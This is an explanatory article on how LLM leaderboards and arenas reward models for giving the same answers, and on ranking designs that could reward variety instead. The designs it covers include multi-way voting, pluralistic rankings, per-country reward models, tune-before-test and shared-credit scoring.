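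Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Simulated players used small language models, chose how random the answers should be, and split the points when their answers matched. For a single player, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini only 68 percent. But with enough players, most did better using Phi. With more randomness, Phi produced more distinct valid answers, while Llama produced many distinct wrong ones. A benchmark that scores one answer at a time would rank Llama first and would not measure this advantage.

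The players in these simulations always made the most profitable choice, whereas real writers rarely know what their competitors are about to publish. Much writing also involves no such competition. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They lose nothing if a colleague's class gets the same problems, unless someone puts the solutions online.

### How pairwise votes remove the reward

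A leaderboard that scores each answer alone doesn't reward being different, because a model loses no points when its rivals give the same answer. Arenas, which compare two answers at a time, have the same problem. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a river metaphor and 40 percent prefer a thief metaphor. A model that offers the river wins 60 percent of its votes against the thief and half against another river. Every developer therefore does best with the river, even if all the others already offer it.

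Suppose ten models compete, and voters choose among all ten answers at once. If nine models offer the river, they split 60 percent of the votes and get about 6.7 percent each, while the one model that offers the thief gets 40 percent. Developers of the river models would gain by switching to the thief until six models offered the river and four the thief, when every model would get 10 percent. Raghavan suggests trying this kind of arena and expects that good but similar models would split their support.

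Few visitors would read ten answers to one request, so a real version would probably show three or four. It would also let a company cheat by entering a near-copy of a rival's model to take some of its votes, which wouldn't work when voters compare only two models at a time.

### Rankings for voters who disagree

Another approach keeps pairwise votes but gives minorities more influence on the ranking. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) imagine six models, A to F. Sixty percent of users rank them from A down to F, and the other 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry formula puts A, B and C at the top. Someone in the minority who tries only the top three will find their three least favorite models and miss F, their favorite.

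Under a proposed rule called local stability, for any k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one lower-ranked model to every model in the top k. In the example, 40 percent of users prefer F to all of the top three, which is more than the permitted third. Moving F up to third place solves the problem. A developer could then rank near the top by serving a large minority well instead of catering to the majority's taste.

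Finding such a ranking requires roughly k comparisons from each user, while an ordinary arena can use a single vote from each visitor. The guarantee is also loose. For a single top-k group, the share of dissatisfied users could be about 16 times the permitted share, though the method did much better in tests based on Arena data. The rule also won't help the thief if nearly everyone prefers the river.

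Separate rankings by task are simpler and can reveal strengths that an overall average hides. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examined TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. A hypothetical model that came sixth on every dataset could rank first overall because its rivals were less consistent. Irreplaceability, meaning how much a model offers that others can't, was the measured quality least related to the usual scores.

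Arena already publishes ratings for many categories of request. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used eight of them to follow developers from 2024 to September 2026. From July 2024, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent. Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind, but some kept distinctive strengths. Cohere, for example, consistently did better in creative writing than expected from its overall rating. Such differences grew at first and later shrank.

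These findings are about how well models do in each category, so two models with different strengths could still write alike. They also don't show that the leaderboard caused the changes. In the researchers' theoretical model, developers who are good at different things can specialize, but shared incentives sometimes lead even very different developers to nearly the same mix of abilities. Separate rankings let users find a specialist, but every developer still faces the same set of targets. Separate rankings also need more votes, since a ranking based on a quarter of the votes has about twice the margin of error.

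### Countries and individuals

Rankings by language or country could protect tastes that would carry little weight in a global average. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to capture such tastes. The study used existing data on how people in seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, chose between answers. A general reward model predicted 58.6 percent of these choices on average, and further training on each country's own data raised the figure to 62.1 percent.

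The country-specific models did much worse on the choices that set a country apart. When people had disagreed with the general model, their country's own model predicted their choice only 27.4 percent of the time. Training only on these disagreements raised that figure to 63.0 percent but lowered overall accuracy to 46.9 percent, worse than guessing. The researchers' best compromise reached 63.4 percent overall and 28.7 percent on the distinctive choices. A national leaderboard with an automatic judge might therefore miss most of what makes the country different. Human voters would avoid this problem but cost more, and the leaderboard would still average over everyone in the country.

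Personalized evaluation measures whether an answer suits a particular user. This is difficult for LLM judges because they tend to confuse personal fit with general quality. In *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), a model instructed only to pretend it knew the user scored more than twice as high on personalization as the same model without that instruction.

Their benchmark solves this by randomizing its simulated users' preferences. In one run, users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want the opposite. The model has to infer the rule from feedback and from how each user writes. Suppose a model is equally persuasive with every user, and a judge scores its persuasiveness at 0.9. With the enthusiastic users, it earns +0.9 in the first run and −0.9 in the second, for an average of zero. Any other fixed style also averages zero, so developers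 have no common style to copy. For every 100 users with whom the best method tested did worse than the unpersonalized model, there were 179 with whom it did better.

This design removes the reward for a house style more completely than style control does. However, it has only been used with simulated people, and it covers style but not ideas. Real users would also have to let the leaderboard see their past conversations. If it succeeded, the best models might all adapt equally well and become hard to tell apart. That would reduce diversity between models, but people's writing could still become more varied because each user would get text closer to their own style.

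A leaderboard can also preserve disagreement by publishing every vote instead of a majority verdict. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ranks models on how well they handle social situations, has at least three people judge each pair of replies. It keeps only the majority's choice and discards pairs on which all three disagree. This makes the verdicts more reliable but hides real differences in taste. Like conformist copying, majority verdicts also make the more common taste look more common than it is. Keeping every vote requires no extra judging, but measuring how divided people are takes more than three votes per pair; Infinity-Chat used 25.

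### Preparing every model for the test

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a procedure that could weaken the incentive to train for a leaderboard. In this procedure, called tune-before-test, the organizers fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. A developer who has already trained for the task gains little, because every rival gets similar training and more of it brings smaller and smaller improvements.

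The researchers prove that ordinary benchmarks generally give developers no stable point at which to stop training for the test. However much each has spent, someone can gain by spending slightly more to overtake a neighbor, or save money by spending less. If every model first receives enough of the same preparation, and some further assumptions hold, developers do best by doing no extra training for the test. In a case study with models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the organizers gave each model 3,000 training steps. A developer would then have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

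Tune-before-test is designed to rank models fairly and does not reward variety. It could still help indirectly, because developers would no longer need to build the style of the test into the models they release. Fine-tuning might make the organizers' copies more alike, but the public would use the originals. This is still speculation for writing, because the case study used a test scored by accuracy. To use the method, an arena would need training data that represents what voters like, as well as permission from companies to fine-tune their private models.

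Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings together, which takes much less work. Readers can then see which models owe their position to length or formatting. But both rankings still come from judging each answer alone, so neither rewards a model for offering something new.

### Noise and quality

A score for variety may also reward randomness. On NoveltyBench, a model that gives ten different answers, each rated 3 out of 10, scores 3.0, while a model that repeats one perfect answer ten times scores 2.24. Llama 3.2 1B gave more distinct answers than any other model tested, and although many were evidently poor, it outscored all three Claude models. Weighting variety by quality is therefore not enough to prevent this problem. Organizers could give no credit to answers below a minimum quality, but they would need a judge that can recognize bad writing without rejecting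 unusual writing.

Even without noise, more variety may mean lower quality. In the worked example, a user who asks only once gets an answer of quality 0.8 instead of 0.9. In the experiments by Jo and Raghavan, writers with an originality bonus scored somewhat lower on technical quality than those with a quality bonus. Among texts of similar quality, the AI-assisted writers with the originality bonus still produced more varied work, so weaker writing doesn't fully explain the gain in variety. Jain and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off may come partly from measuring variety and quality in ways that ignore the task. Publishing the two scores separately would let users decide how much quality to give up for variety.

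### The same varied list

If developers all optimize for the same variety score, their models may still converge on the same answers. Suppose every developer trains a model to offer the same five metaphors for time. Each model would score 0.60, the same as if each offered a different five, but users would gain no variety by switching assistants. This is a realistic risk because models that avoid the most common answer already tend to share a second choice.

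The shared list would still be an improvement. If every model chose evenly among the same five metaphors, two people would get the same one only 20 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent when the river metaphor dominates. Scoring models on within-model diversity can therefore make people's texts more varied even if the models don't become more different from one another. Sharing a list matters less as the list gets longer and the models choose from it more evenly.

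To reward diversity between models as well, a leaderboard has to compare each model's answers with those of the other models. Counting models isn't enough. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) measures a group's diversity by its effective number of models. When all models have equal weight, this equals the actual number of models, so five identical copies would score five.

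One solution is to divide the credit for each idea among the AI models that offer it, as in Raghavan's model. In this example, three AI models each offer two good metaphors for time, and each metaphor is worth one point.

| Model | Metaphors | Scored alone | With shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | river, thief | 2 | 0.83 |
| Y | river, thief | 2 | 0.83 |
| Z | river, candle | 2 | 1.33 |

The river metaphor earns each model a third of a point, and the thief metaphor earns X and Y half a point each. If Y replaces the thief with a ladder, its score rises to 1.33. X also gains, because it no longer shares the thief. The three scores always add up to the number of different metaphors, which here rises from three to four. A developer can therefore raise its score by adding to the variety available to users across all the models.

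A score that rewards variety would need human answers to the same requests as a baseline, because a model that uses the river metaphor as often as people do isn't too conventional. Giving popular ideas more points would keep developers from abandoning a good metaphor just because others use it. The judge would also have to recognize reworded ideas, or developers could earn points by swapping in synonyms.

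A distinctive model would also lose credit if a rival distilled it, even though the original hadn't changed. The organizers could prevent this by comparing each model only with those available when it was released. They could also keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, so that developers couldn't prepare answers in advance.

How much people benefit from variety among models depends on which models they use. If ten models are equally popular, the effective number of models is ten. If one has 91 percent of the users and the other nine have 1 percent each, the effective number is only about 1.6, however different the models are. In that case, variety within the most popular model could matter more to the public as a whole than any difference between models.

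### Use by late 2026

When Zhang and colleagues released NoveltyBench in April 2025, they knew of no widely used benchmark for the variety of a model's answers. Other researchers have since used NoveltyBench to test training methods. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) used it to test a method for making models more creative, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to study how fine-tuning affects variety. Meta employs most of the researchers behind the task-dependent measure. None of this shows that a developer has made variety a condition for releasing a model, and it is unclear whether any large company has.

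Public arenas have adopted some of the designs that don't measure variety. Arena's data for September 2026 contains ratings in 28 categories, and Compar:IA lets visitors see its ranking with or without the style adjustment. These ratings all come from votes between two models' answers, so a model doesn't raise its rating by offering ideas that its rivals lack.

Arena could start measuring how much models' answers overlap without collecting new votes. Many visitors send the same requests, and the site stores the answers. Its operators could group the answers to each repeated request by idea and publish how often each model gives an idea that few others do. Developers would then see how conventional their models are, even if the figure didn't affect the ranking.
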